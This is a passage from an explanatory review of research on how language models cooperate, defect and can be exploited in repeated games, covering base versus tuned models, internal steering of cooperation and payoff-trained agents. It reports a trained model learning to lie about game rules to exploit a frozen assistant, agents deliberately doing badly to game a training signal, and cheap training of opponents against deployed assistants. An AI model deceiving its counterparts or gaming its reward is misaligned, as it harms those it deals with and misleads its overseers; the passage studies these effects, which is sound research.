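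In the repeated public goods game with 40 rounds visible, the later versions contributed 0.8 percentage points less often than the supervised ones, so the advantage disappears on average. But the results varied widely by family. Zephyr's later version contributed 35 points more often than its supervised version, while DeepSeekMath's contributed 32 points less often. DeepSeekMath's later training rewarded correct mathematics rather than answers people prefer, so it arguably doesn't belong in a test of preference training. Without it, the later versions contributed about 4.5 points more often on average, because of Zephyr.

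The traveller's dilemma is another exception. Two players each name a price, and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price also gets a bonus, and the other pays an equal penalty. The pair does better when both name high prices, but either player can gain by slightly undercutting the other. If both name 9, they get 9 each. With a bonus of 1.7, a player who names 8 against a partner's 9 gets 9.7, and the partner gets 6.3.

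On a scale from 0 to 100, prices averaged about 40 in the base models, 67 in the supervised versions and 62 in the later versions. Random choices would average 50. Prices rose in six of the seven families after supervised fine-tuning. Training appears to make models both more cooperative and easier to exploit, although SmolLM2's base average of 4 contributes a good deal to the difference.

### What happens when models see more of the past

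The tuned versions cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. Across the six two-option games, showing 40 rounds instead of 2 reduced cooperation by 1.2 points in the base models, 8.1 in the supervised versions and 10.9 in the later versions. Some of the same researchers had named this drop the "memory curse" in an earlier paper.

Most of the change appears during supervised fine-tuning. The supervised versions lost 6.9 points more than the base models, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 13.7, because there were only seven families. The later versions lost another 2.8 points on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

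Part of the contrast with the base models comes from their fixed answers. A model that always cooperates can't react to a longer history, and SmolLM2's base model changed by 0.0 points. Two base models did become less cooperative with more history, InternLM2's by 7.6 points and Nemotron's by 6.0. Cooperation fell less in InternLM2's tuned versions than in its base model.

This fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that assistant training produces unconditional cooperators, whose behaviour shouldn't depend on how much of the past they can see. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which one player withdraws cooperation after a defection, the others see this and do the same, and nobody readily starts cooperating again. With 40 rounds visible, an early defection stays in the prompt for much longer than it would with a shorter history.

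In a separate test, the supervised and later versions received the same prompts with or without records saved from earlier public goods games. When the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, including the record reduced contributions by 16 points in the supervised versions and 22 points in the later ones. Both versions received the same records, so differences between their partners can't explain the result. But removing a record also shortens the prompt, which may itself change the answer. The test didn't include base models.

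### What self-play can reveal about defectors

A low rate of cooperation in self-play limits how forgiving a model can be, although self-play differs from playing a constant defector. Tülu's later version donated in 5.9 per cent of rounds. Its partners were copies of it, so each also donated in 5.9 per cent of rounds on average, and at least 94.1 per cent of rounds therefore followed a defection by at least one partner. Even if every donation came in those rounds, the model would have donated in at most 6.3 per cent of them (5.9/94.1).

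If a model cooperates with its copies in a share p of rounds, its rate of cooperation after a defection is at most p/(1 − p), ignoring the opening round. For the later versions in the donation game, this limit is below 7 per cent in five families, 18 per cent in Zephyr and 53 per cent in InternLM2, so only InternLM2 could have been very forgiving. These figures average over 200 rounds, so the other models could still have been forgiving near the start of a game.

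The calculation says nothing about base models such as SmolLM2's, whose copies almost never defected.

Another experiment comes closer to testing exploitation. Liu and colleagues gave all 21 models the same invented records and asked for one decision. They used seven scripts at three lengths each, plus a prompt with no record, for 22 conditions in total. In one script, only the tested model cooperates, which puts it in the position of an exploited cooperator. In another, everyone cooperates for 20 rounds and then the partners stop.

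Breaking down the results for these two scripts by training stage would address the claim directly, but the researchers report only averages over all 22 conditions. It would be especially useful to compare four scripts in which the moves stay the same throughout: everyone cooperates, nobody does, only the tested model does, or only its partners do. This would show whether a model responds to its partners' behaviour or just repeats its own. Base models in particular might keep donating after a record of their own donations just because the text so far contains nothing else.

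The published averages show that the tuned versions sometimes cooperate more than they do in self-play. When another round was likely, the models donated in 64 per cent of these single decisions, averaged over all three stages. Even if the base models had donated every time, the tuned versions would have averaged 46 per cent, compared with 10 to 14 per cent in self-play. Many of the invented records show cooperative partners, which may have encouraged the models to donate. The scripted tests also asked for a choice without a rationale, which could have raised the rate too.

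### One family through seven stages

Liu and colleagues followed a Nemotron model through six successive training stages after the base model. The table shows average cooperation in five games. The last column gives the estimated fall in cooperation from the most to the least favourable payoffs in repeated play with 40 rounds visible.

| Version | Single decisions (%) | Repeated play, 40 rounds visible (%) | Fall across payoffs (points) |
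| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 55.4 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.9 | 45.5 | 12.1 |
| RLHF | 55.9 | 38.6 | 12.6 |
| Instruction-following training | 67.1 | 53.1 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics training | 65.8 | 54.2 | 6.8 |
| Programming training | 61.4 | 53.4 | 12.6 |
| Software-repair training | 62.4 | 52.0 | 12.8 |

RLHF made the model more cooperative in single decisions but less cooperative in repeated play. The next stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded obeying explicit constraints on the form of an answer, raised cooperation in repeated play by 14.5 points and made the model almost indifferent to the payoffs. That reward did not concern kindness or fairness, so an increase in cooperation after assistant training need not come from the part that rewards being agreeable.

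After the instruction-following stage, the model still responded to its partners' record, cooperating 11.4 points less when shown 40 rounds than when shown 2. Later training on programming restored its sensitivity to payoffs. These results come from one model family, with five runs for each combination of game and payoffs. The estimates of payoff sensitivity vary widely between runs.

Cooperation in repeated play fell after RLHF and then rose by more than it had fallen, so comparing only the base model with the finished one would show just a modest rise, from 46 to 52 per cent.

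### Base models as imitators of people

Base models might cooperate because they imitate people, who often cooperate in experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of imitation on records from hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. The study measured how much probability each model gave to the answers participants chose. Base models predicted these answers better than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison.

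The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. It grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, partly because the newer base models were better than the older ones. Tuned models often give more extreme probabilities, which could have hurt their scores. But they also matched people's choices less often, so extreme probabilities can't be the whole explanation.

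The experiments include repeated two-player games and a public goods game, but Binz and colleagues measured how well the models predict people, not how much the models cooperate. A tuned model could fit people's behaviour worse by being either too generous or too selfish. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on records of human behaviour, and it became better at predicting people in new tasks. Whether training after the base stage makes a model less human-like therefore depends on what the training rewards.

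Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The base models predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The tuned models, however, did better in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, and in games played only once.

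They conclude that training makes models predict what people approve of instead of what people do. On this view, raters reward fair and cooperative answers, so tuned models give too little weight to bluffing and retaliation. That would fit the claim that assistants forgive too easily, but the tuned versions in *Coopshift* withdrew cooperation readily. In the games played once, tuned models' predictions were also closer than the base models' to the game-theoretic equilibrium. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is to defect, an answer that training for approval would be unlikely to favour.

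The study put each model in a player's position, recorded the probability it gave to each move, and correlated those probabilities with people's choices. This correlation can't show whether a model cooperates more before or after assistant training, because adding 20 percentage points to its probability of cooperating in every round would leave the correlation unchanged. The average probabilities of cooperating, both overall and after a defection, would show the difference, but the study compares only the correlations.

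Base models predict people well, yet in *Coopshift* they often gave the same answer almost every time. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. In prediction, the models continue a record that people produced, in a strict format, and Shapira and colleagues excluded models that put too little probability on valid answers. Models that play the game continue a record that they and their copies produced. An early run of cooperative moves can then perpetuate itself, because a model trained to continue text tends to repeat a pattern that fills its prompt.

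Larger models may behave differently, since base models' advantage at predicting people grew with model size. *Coopshift* tests models only up to 8 billion parameters, and the companies behind the leading commercial assistants generally don't release their base models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on the systems people are most likely to use as negotiators.

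## The internal signal behind cooperative choices

Comparing a base model's moves with its tuned version's shows whether training changed the outcome, but not how either model arrived at its answer. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the calculations in between. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Paraskevas Lekeas and Giorgos Stamatopoulos did this for the prisoner's dilemma. They concluded that Llama-3-8B already leaned towards cooperation before assistant training, and that the training restrained this tendency. ("Nash play" means playing the game's equilibrium, which in a single prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect.)

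A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds its own contribution. After the last layer, an output step turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this output step after an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Later layers may use the same numbers for something else, so an early reading isn't necessarily a provisional decision.

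### From defection to cooperation and back

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave 50 prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the assistant version, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They called the moves Cooperate and Defect, used the standard payoffs and told the model to maximise its own total. Each prompt included an invented record of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected. After each layer, they compared the probabilities of the two moves and ignored all other words.

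The lens gives Defect a higher probability than Cooperate up to layer 23. The probability of Cooperate then rises to 95 per cent at layer 30 and falls to 39 per cent at the last layer.

In 50-round games against a copy of itself, the model cooperated in about 2 per cent of rounds, so that final 39 per cent is not its cooperation rate. The lens compares two words at a point where the model would probably write neither. The lens prompts left out the chat format that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. They also included an instruction to reason step by step before answering, so the model was not about to name a move. In the continuations that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos sampled, it wrote "Please respond with your answer".

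The late rise also appears in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, where cooperation stands at 82 and 59 per cent respectively after the last layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of this last correction matches how much each model cooperates, but their own games fit this poorly. Both larger models cooperated in every round when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, Llama-3-70B almost never cooperated, while Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did.

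The researchers also tried to trace the rise to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. Switching off the five heads that attend most to the partner's past moves changed the probability of cooperation by only 4 percentage points. Switching off all 32 heads in layer 10 changed it by 22 points. The tendency seems to be spread across the network, or at least doesn't depend on those five heads.

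### The same reading before assistant training

In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the probability of Cooperate passes 60 per cent by layer 13, reaches about 99 per cent at layers 27 and 28, and does not fall back. This is evidence that assistant training didn't create the tendency to cooperate, because the base model would then show less of it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model absorbed it from human writing, which is mostly cooperative in tone, but they say they haven't tested this interpretation. The result agrees with *Coopshift*, in which most tuned versions cooperated less than their base models in the prisoner's dilemma.

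The base-model comparison still covers only one pair of models and comes from an earlier protocol. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have since repeated their other lens readings on a fixed set of prompts. Under the earlier protocol, the assistant version peaked at 82 per cent and ended at 71, according to an earlier version of the paper. The like-for-like gap is therefore between 99 and 71 per cent, much smaller than between 99 and 39, and both models ended up favouring cooperation. New prompts and corrected code can change such readings a great deal; for Llama-3-70B, they raised the final figure from 45 to 82 per cent.

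The base model's lean towards cooperation may also have little to do with the game. The prompt lists Cooperate before Defect, and a model without instruction training may favour the first option or ignore the instruction to maximise its payoff.

### Changing the choice from inside

To test whether the internal signal affects the choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos altered it and watched the output. They averaged the residual stream at layer 22 over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible residual streams. They then removed whatever amount of this direction the residual stream contained at the final token and replaced it with a fixed amount, c:

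h ← h − (h · v)v + cv

Here h is the residual stream and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The probability of cooperating was 0 at c = −30, 39 per cent at c = 0, and 93 per cent at c = 30. It rose at every step in between, and the model's text stayed fluent throughout.

The direction itself is harder to reproduce. When the researchers extracted it again from three new sets of prompts, the new directions were almost identical to one another but nearly at right angles to the original. They also tried three random directions. The table gives the probability of cooperating at the two extremes, compared with 39 per cent without any intervention.

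| Direction | c = −30 (%) | c = 30 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 93 |
| New extraction A | 5 | 8 |
| New extraction B | 2 | 51 |
| New extraction C | 3 | 21 |
| Random 1 | 79 | 11 |
| Random 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Random 3 | 86 | 4 |

Setting two of the three new directions to their cooperative extreme made cooperation less likely than usual. Two of the random directions moved the choice by 68 and 82 points, not far short of the original direction's 93. Which end of a random direction favours cooperation is arbitrary. The experiment shows that changes at layer 22 can control the choice, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has one dedicated signal for cooperation, especially because the published results for random directions cover too few settings to tell whether the original direction's steady rise is unusual.

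### Steering altruism in other models

Other researchers have made models more generous in similar ways. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, collected altruistic and self-interested answers to 50 moral dilemmas and computed the average difference between the activations for the two sets at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. Adding three times this difference to the model's activations while it played the dictator game raised its average gift from $15 to $55 out of $100. Cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma also rose quickly.

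Steering away from altruism worked less well. Gifts fell slightly at first, but stronger steering in the same direction raised them again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of a single direction. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that their late cooperative rise explains the asymmetry, but their own model was easier to steer towards defection than towards cooperation. When they added their direction instead of fixing its amount, a push of 5 units towards defection cut the probability of cooperating to under 1 per cent, while a push of 10 units towards cooperation raised it only to 82 per cent.

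Steering can also raise or lower generosity in another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the residual stream into many separate features, some with a recognisable meaning. They identified the features that differed most between prompts describing the player as generous and prompts describing it as selfish, and combined some of them into a steering direction. In a trust game, where an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it, steering towards generosity raised the average investment from 16 to 43 per cent of the model's money, and steering the other way cut it to 3 per cent. The same direction barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it doesn't simply push numbers up or down.

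Zhang and colleagues found that features they linked to strategy, through words such as "split" and "minimal", had a large effect on gifts, while features linked to positive or negative feeling had little effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that general warmth drives the generosity, although the researchers sorted the features with a word list they made by hand.

A model can also sound more forgiving while acting less forgivingly. Sun and Zhang built a second direction from answers about giving people another chance. When they steered the model towards it, an automated judge rated the model as more forgiving, but its decisions in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games became less forgiving. After a partner had kept all the money in an earlier trust game, the strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30. A reader of the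 transcript might think this model is easy to exploit when it has become more careful.

Neither steering study compares a base model with its tuned version, so neither can show whether assistant training produced the directions it found. A developer could still use such a direction to change an agent's generosity.

### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the wording of the prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. Three models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, had cooperated with copies of themselves in every round. They kept doing so when the prompt no longer named the game, when it no longer stated the equilibrium, and when the payoffs were on a different scale. When neutral labels replaced the words Cooperate and Defect, both the constant cooperation and the internal pattern disappeared.

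A wider test used 48 games with random payoffs and moves called Circle and Square. Six of them had the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers report how far play was from equilibrium, on a scale that runs in a dilemma from 0 (both players always defect) to 2 (both always cooperate). Half of this distance is the highest average cooperation rate that could have produced it, which gives these upper limits:

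| Model | Named prisoner's dilemma (%) | Six dilemmas with neutral labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 12 |

Cooperation fell sharply in the three larger models, though the payoffs changed as well as the labels. It rose in the smallest model, which cooperated in about 96 per cent of rounds in one of the neutral dilemmas. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that no model locked into cooperation on any of these dilemmas. The smallest model's near-constant defection in the named game may also depend on the wording.

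An experiment that calls its moves Cooperate and Defect may thus measure a response to two words with strong moral associations. A high cooperation rate in such a study is poor evidence of what the model would do when choosing a price or a delivery date. The same doubt applies to the comparison with the base model, because those prompts also used these names. Before assistant training, the model may have had a preference for the word "Cooperate" more than a willingness to accept a lower payoff to help a partner. Akata and colleagues and Affonso avoided this problem by labelling the moves with neutral letters.

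But other models cooperate readily even when the moves have neutral labels. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) called the moves L and R and asked each model 50 times for its first-round move. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times. Unlike Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompt, their basic prompt didn't tell the models to maximise their own payoff, which may matter as much as the labels. Llama 3.3 also always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, whereas in Affonso's games, which also used neutral labels, it returned only 14 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves.

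### Pairing cooperative models with a defector

The three larger models cooperated conditionally, even in a game whose wording strongly encouraged cooperation. They never defected against copies of themselves, but unconditional cooperators would behave the same way, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested them by pairing all four of their models with one another. Larger models paired with each other cooperated for the whole game, while any larger model paired with Llama-3-8B responded to its defection by defecting too.

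The researchers call this effect contagious and refer to mixed "populations", but each game had only two players. They did not test whether a model that had met a defector would later defect against someone else.

To see how models respond to a defection, Pal and colleagues told each model the result of the previous round and asked for its next move. They separated rounds in which only the partner had defected from rounds in which both had. The first two columns below give the cooperation rates they found for four of the models. The last two apply those rates to a long game against a partner that always defects, using Pal and colleagues' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

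| Model | After only the partner defected (%) | After both defected (%) | Cooperation with a constant defector (%) | Defector's points per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 42 | 30 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 56 | 43 | 2.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 always retaliated, but only once. After both players defected, it cooperated again, so a constant defector would alternate between 5 points and 1 point. Claude would average 0.5 points per round, while the defector would average 3, the same as it would get by cooperating, and so would have no reason to stop defecting.

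These figures probably exaggerate how forgiving the models would be in a real game. Each prompt described only one past round, so the models could not tell a partner who had defected ten times from one who had defected once. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model that was given the full record in Affonso's games, rarely forgave a defection.

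## Agents trained on payoffs

Assistant training rewards answers that people like. An agent can instead learn from its own score in a game, which should make it hard to exploit because being cheated lowers its reward. But an agent that always defects is also hard to exploit, and it never gets the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation brings. Payoff training tends to produce whatever strategy earns the most against the agent's training partner. When two learners train together, the result has usually been defection.

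### Small networks

According to Piche and colleagues, Sandholm and Crites found in 1996 that small networks learning the repeated prisoner's dilemma tend to settle on always defecting. Foerster and colleagues found the same in 2018 with policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO.

Because of the payoffs, two learners that start out choosing at random drift toward defection. At first, cooperating earns 1.5 points per round on average and defecting earns 3, so both learners defect more. Once the partner nearly always defects, cooperating earns about 0 and defecting about 1, so the drift continues. Cooperating would earn more only if the partner rewarded it in the next round, and a partner who chooses at random doesn't.

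An agent must remember past cooperation to reward it, but memory alone doesn't ensure cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that mutual defection remains an equilibrium for agents with memory. Even in the simplest case, where each player remembers one round, constant defection can attract learners more strongly than the strategies that sustain cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built reciprocity into their agent by hand. The agent, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), uses self-play to learn two strategies, one that maximises both players' total reward and one that maximises only its own. It starts with the cooperative strategy. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner stands to gain from that move than from the cooperative move, and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly until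 the partner has lost more than it gained. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a defection gains the partner 2 points and each round of punishment loses it 2, so two rounds of punishment are enough. A constant defector would then earn 5, 1 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.3, compared with 3 for cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, if the partner loses enough when cooperation ends, even a partner who knows exactly how the agent works does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. Because the agent judges a move by how much the partner stands to gain from it, it doesn't punish a partner for cooperating in an unfamiliar way.

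Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule instead. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy as if the partner's strategy were fixed. Their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), also models how the partner will learn from what happens. If punishing a defection now would push the partner's next update towards cooperation, a LOLA agent counts that later benefit in its own update. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which Piche and colleagues consider impractical for language models, since these can have billions of parameters.

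### Two language models learning together

Language models start with an advantage over small networks because they have already learned human norms of cooperation. In a November 2025 paper, Piche and colleagues tested whether these norms keep the models from learning to defect.

Piche and colleagues trained the models with a version of GRPO, which normally compares several answers to the same prompt. In a game, each prompt contains all the earlier turns, so sampling several replies at every turn soon takes too much compute. They instead ran K complete games from the same random starting conditions. A player's advantage in round t is its discounted total from round t onwards, minus the average of the same total in the other K − 1 games. Suppose a player's totals from round one are 30, 22, 18 and 14 in four such games. Its advantage is 30 − 18 = 12 in the first game and 14 − 23.3 = −9.3 in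 the last. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely, and each player learns only from its own totals.

The models played three games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. In another, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. The players say at the same time how many of each item they want. If together they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.

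The remaining game, Trust-and-Split, is the coin game in which GPT-OSS-120B lost to a trained opponent. The players split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither player can see the other's hand, so they have to rely on messages. If both are honest and cooperate, they give all the coins to the player with the winning hand. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, and each averages 27.5.

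Every model became greedy in every game. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, had 4 to 8 billion parameters and had already been through assistant training. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all initially scored above the mutual-defection level, then gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy players before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play.

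In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim everything, including items worth more to the other player. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

The fixed number of rounds probably doesn't explain this, because Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed length and games of random length. Assistant training may have made these models more inclined to cooperate, but if so, the effect was easy to remove, since one training run on the prisoner's dilemma took about six hours on a single graphics processor.

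### Training an opponent against a fixed model

The greedy models gained nothing by lying to each other, because the other player claimed all the coins regardless of the message. Lying increases a player's reward if its partner accepts false messages, and Qwen-2.5-7B, trained against the frozen GPT-OSS-120B, learned to lie about which hand wins. If it held scissors and its partner held rock, it wrote that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer of them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and the gap between their rewards kept growing during training.

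GPT-OSS-120B needed only the rules of rock-paper-scissors to catch this lie. In the example that Piche and colleagues print, it reasoned about arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be deceiving it. Both hands and both claims became public after each round, so it also had the chance to notice the deception and retaliate.

The attack succeeded on average over three training runs. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, lost to a trained opponent in a similar way after about 150 training steps, though Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once. They set both victims to low reasoning effort, and the models might have detected the lie with more reasoning. They also didn't compare victims with different assistant training, so the experiment can't show whether helpfulness training made these models gullible.

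Such an attack is cheap. The run against GPT-5 nano cost roughly $300 in OpenAI fees, and each run took about 56 hours. A released assistant stays the same until its next update, so anyone who can message it can train an opponent against it. The payoff-trained buyer that bargained over Amazon products also learned against a single fixed seller, and part of its skill carried over to a stronger seller.

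### Rewarding the joint score

The simplest way to prevent greed is to reward each player for the two players' combined total. Piche and colleagues trained models this way, and in Trust-and-Split these models earned 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum. Against the greedy models, they earned 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6. They would have earned about 27.5 if they had been greedy too.

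These cooperators gave away even more than honesty required. Against a player who always claims everything, an honest cooperator gets half the coins when it has the winning hand and none when it has the losing one, and averages 25 points. These cooperators averaged only 17.5. If the greedy models always claimed all ten coins, the two averages imply that the cooperators got only about 3.4 coins in rounds when they had the winning hand, instead of the 5 they would have got by claiming all ten.

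Lerer and Peysakhovich's joint-score agents had the same weakness in the Coins game.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate with each other without being easy to exploit. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It aims for the same effect as LOLA but needs only a small change to ordinary training. In ordinary training, player 1's move in round t becomes more or less likely according to its own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

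credit = A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. A¹ₜ is player 1's advantage in round t, and A²ₜ is player 2's. The discount γ gives more weight to recent rounds, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum is a discounted record of how well player 1 has done so far.

Take round three of a game in which player 1's advantages were −2 in round one and −1 in round two, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The sum is

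0.9² × (−2) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.62 − 0.90 = −2.52

Multiplying by βγ, which is 0.9, gives about −2.27, so the credit for player 1's next move is A¹ₜ − 2.27 × A²ₜ. A move that gains player 2 a point and doesn't affect player 1 has a credit of −2.27, so training makes it less likely. A move that gains both players a point still has a negative credit, −1.27. But a punishment that takes a point from each player has a credit of −1 + 2.27 = 1.27, so training makes it more likely.

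If player 1's earlier advantages had been +2 and +1, the added term would have the opposite sign, and a move that benefits player 2 by 1 point would gain 2.27 in credit. Over many games, player 1 learns to help player 2 when the game has gone well for player 1 so far, and to hurt player 2 when it has gone badly.

The sum is negative whether the partner cheated or player 1 made a mistake. Piche and colleagues found that if β is too large, the agents can exploit this by doing badly on purpose, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. They therefore used the smallest β that reliably prevented greed in each game.

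Calculating the credit requires both players' rewards, which the researchers have during training. The finished agent is an ordinary language model that sees only its own information.

### How the aligned agents played

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a scripted cooperator, and they lost to a defector only in the first round, much as tit-for-tat does. The table gives average points per round in the other two games. The cooperators and defectors were scripted in Split No-Comm, while in Trust-and-Split the cooperators were models trained on the joint score and the defectors were models trained on their own score.

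| First player against second | Split No-Comm: first | Split No-Comm: second | Trust-and-Split: first | Trust-and-Split: second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defector against defector | 82.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator against defector | 68.3 | 141.7 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Aligned agent against aligned agent | 109.8 | 109.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Aligned agent against cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
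| Aligned agent against defector | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Defectors gained slightly at the aligned agents' expense. Lerer and Peysakhovich's safety measure is a player's payoff against a defector minus what another defector would have earned in its place. On this measure, the aligned agents score −0.5 and −1.3 in the two games, while the cooperators score −14.2 and −10.0. A defector would also have earned more by cooperating, since aligned agents earn far more with each other than a defector earns against them.

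The aligned agents took advantage of partners who never retaliate, which tit-for-tat would not do. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 points per round against an unconditional cooperator, which earned 102.7. The agents seem to have learned to cooperate only as far as the partner makes it worthwhile.

The averages in the table also hide differences between training runs. In each of the two games, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended with agents that always defect. If those two runs earned the usual score for defectors, the six successful runs averaged about 119 points out of a maximum of about 128 in Split No-Comm, and about 46 out of 50 in Trust-and-Split. A developer would therefore have to test each trained agent before using it.

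In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze the aligned agents and used ordinary GRPO to train new opponents against them in Trust-and-Split. The opponents learned to cooperate. GRPO had made models greedy when they trained together and dishonest when they trained against GPT-OSS-120B, so a learner's behaviour depends heavily on how its partner responds. Another attack might still succeed, and the researchers don't claim to have proved a limit on how much the agents can lose.

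The method also failed on the only other model family they tried. They trained OLMo-3-7B on Trust-and-Split with the same settings as Qwen. In all three runs, its answers became increasingly random after about 400 steps and eventually became malformed. Different settings might have prevented this.

Teaching an agent to influence its partner doesn't always make the agent cooperative. Piche and colleagues cite work by Segura and colleagues (2025), in which language-model agents learned to steer opponents into positions where the agents could exploit them.

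### Training against more than one partner

During Advantage Alignment, the learner played half of its games against earlier saved versions of itself. In self-play, an agent can become good at beating its current self and forget how to deal with older strategies. Playing against earlier versions should help prevent this. Piche and colleagues tested how much each part of the method helped by removing it. The table shows the average points per round, over three runs, for agents playing copies of themselves.

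| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that share starting conditions | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The agents became greedy in Split No-Comm if they didn't play earlier versions of themselves, but this made little difference in the other two games. Removing the added term made them greedy in all three games, even though they still played earlier versions of themselves.

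Earlier versions of one model offer only a narrow range of partners, though. If they were all greedy or all naive, the learner would learn nothing about reciprocity from playing them. Including some partners who reciprocate should teach it more. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat outscores constant defection even when only a few partners play tit-for-tat and the rest defect, so a learner rewarded only for its own score would have a reason to tell the two kinds of partner apart.

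### Selfish and moral rewards

A model trained against a partner who reciprocates can still learn to defect if the reward covers only one round at a time. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a small Google assistant model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the moves action1 and action2 and showed only the previous round. The model learned to defect when it trained against tit-for-tat with its own points as the reward.

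Constant defection is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat. Over five rounds that follow mutual cooperation, it earns 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points, while constant cooperation earns 15. The model probably chose to defect because the reward for each move was only that round's points, and in a single round defecting always earns more. In the experiments of Piche and colleagues, by contrast, points from later rounds counted towards each move's reward, so a learner could discover that cooperating with a reciprocating partner earns more points over time.

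Tennant and colleagues compared this selfish reward with three others. A norm-based reward subtracts 3 points if the model defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and is otherwise zero. A joint reward adds both players' points together. A combined reward gives the model its own points but applies the same 3-point penalty. The researchers trained models mainly against tit-for-tat or another learning model, but also against partners that always defect, always cooperate or play at random.

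With a partner who always defects, the four rewards encourage quite different behaviour. After the first round, each move earns the following reward:

| Reward | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own points | 0 | 1 |
| Norm | 0 | 0 |
| Joint points | 4 | 2 |
| Own points and norm | 0 | 1 |

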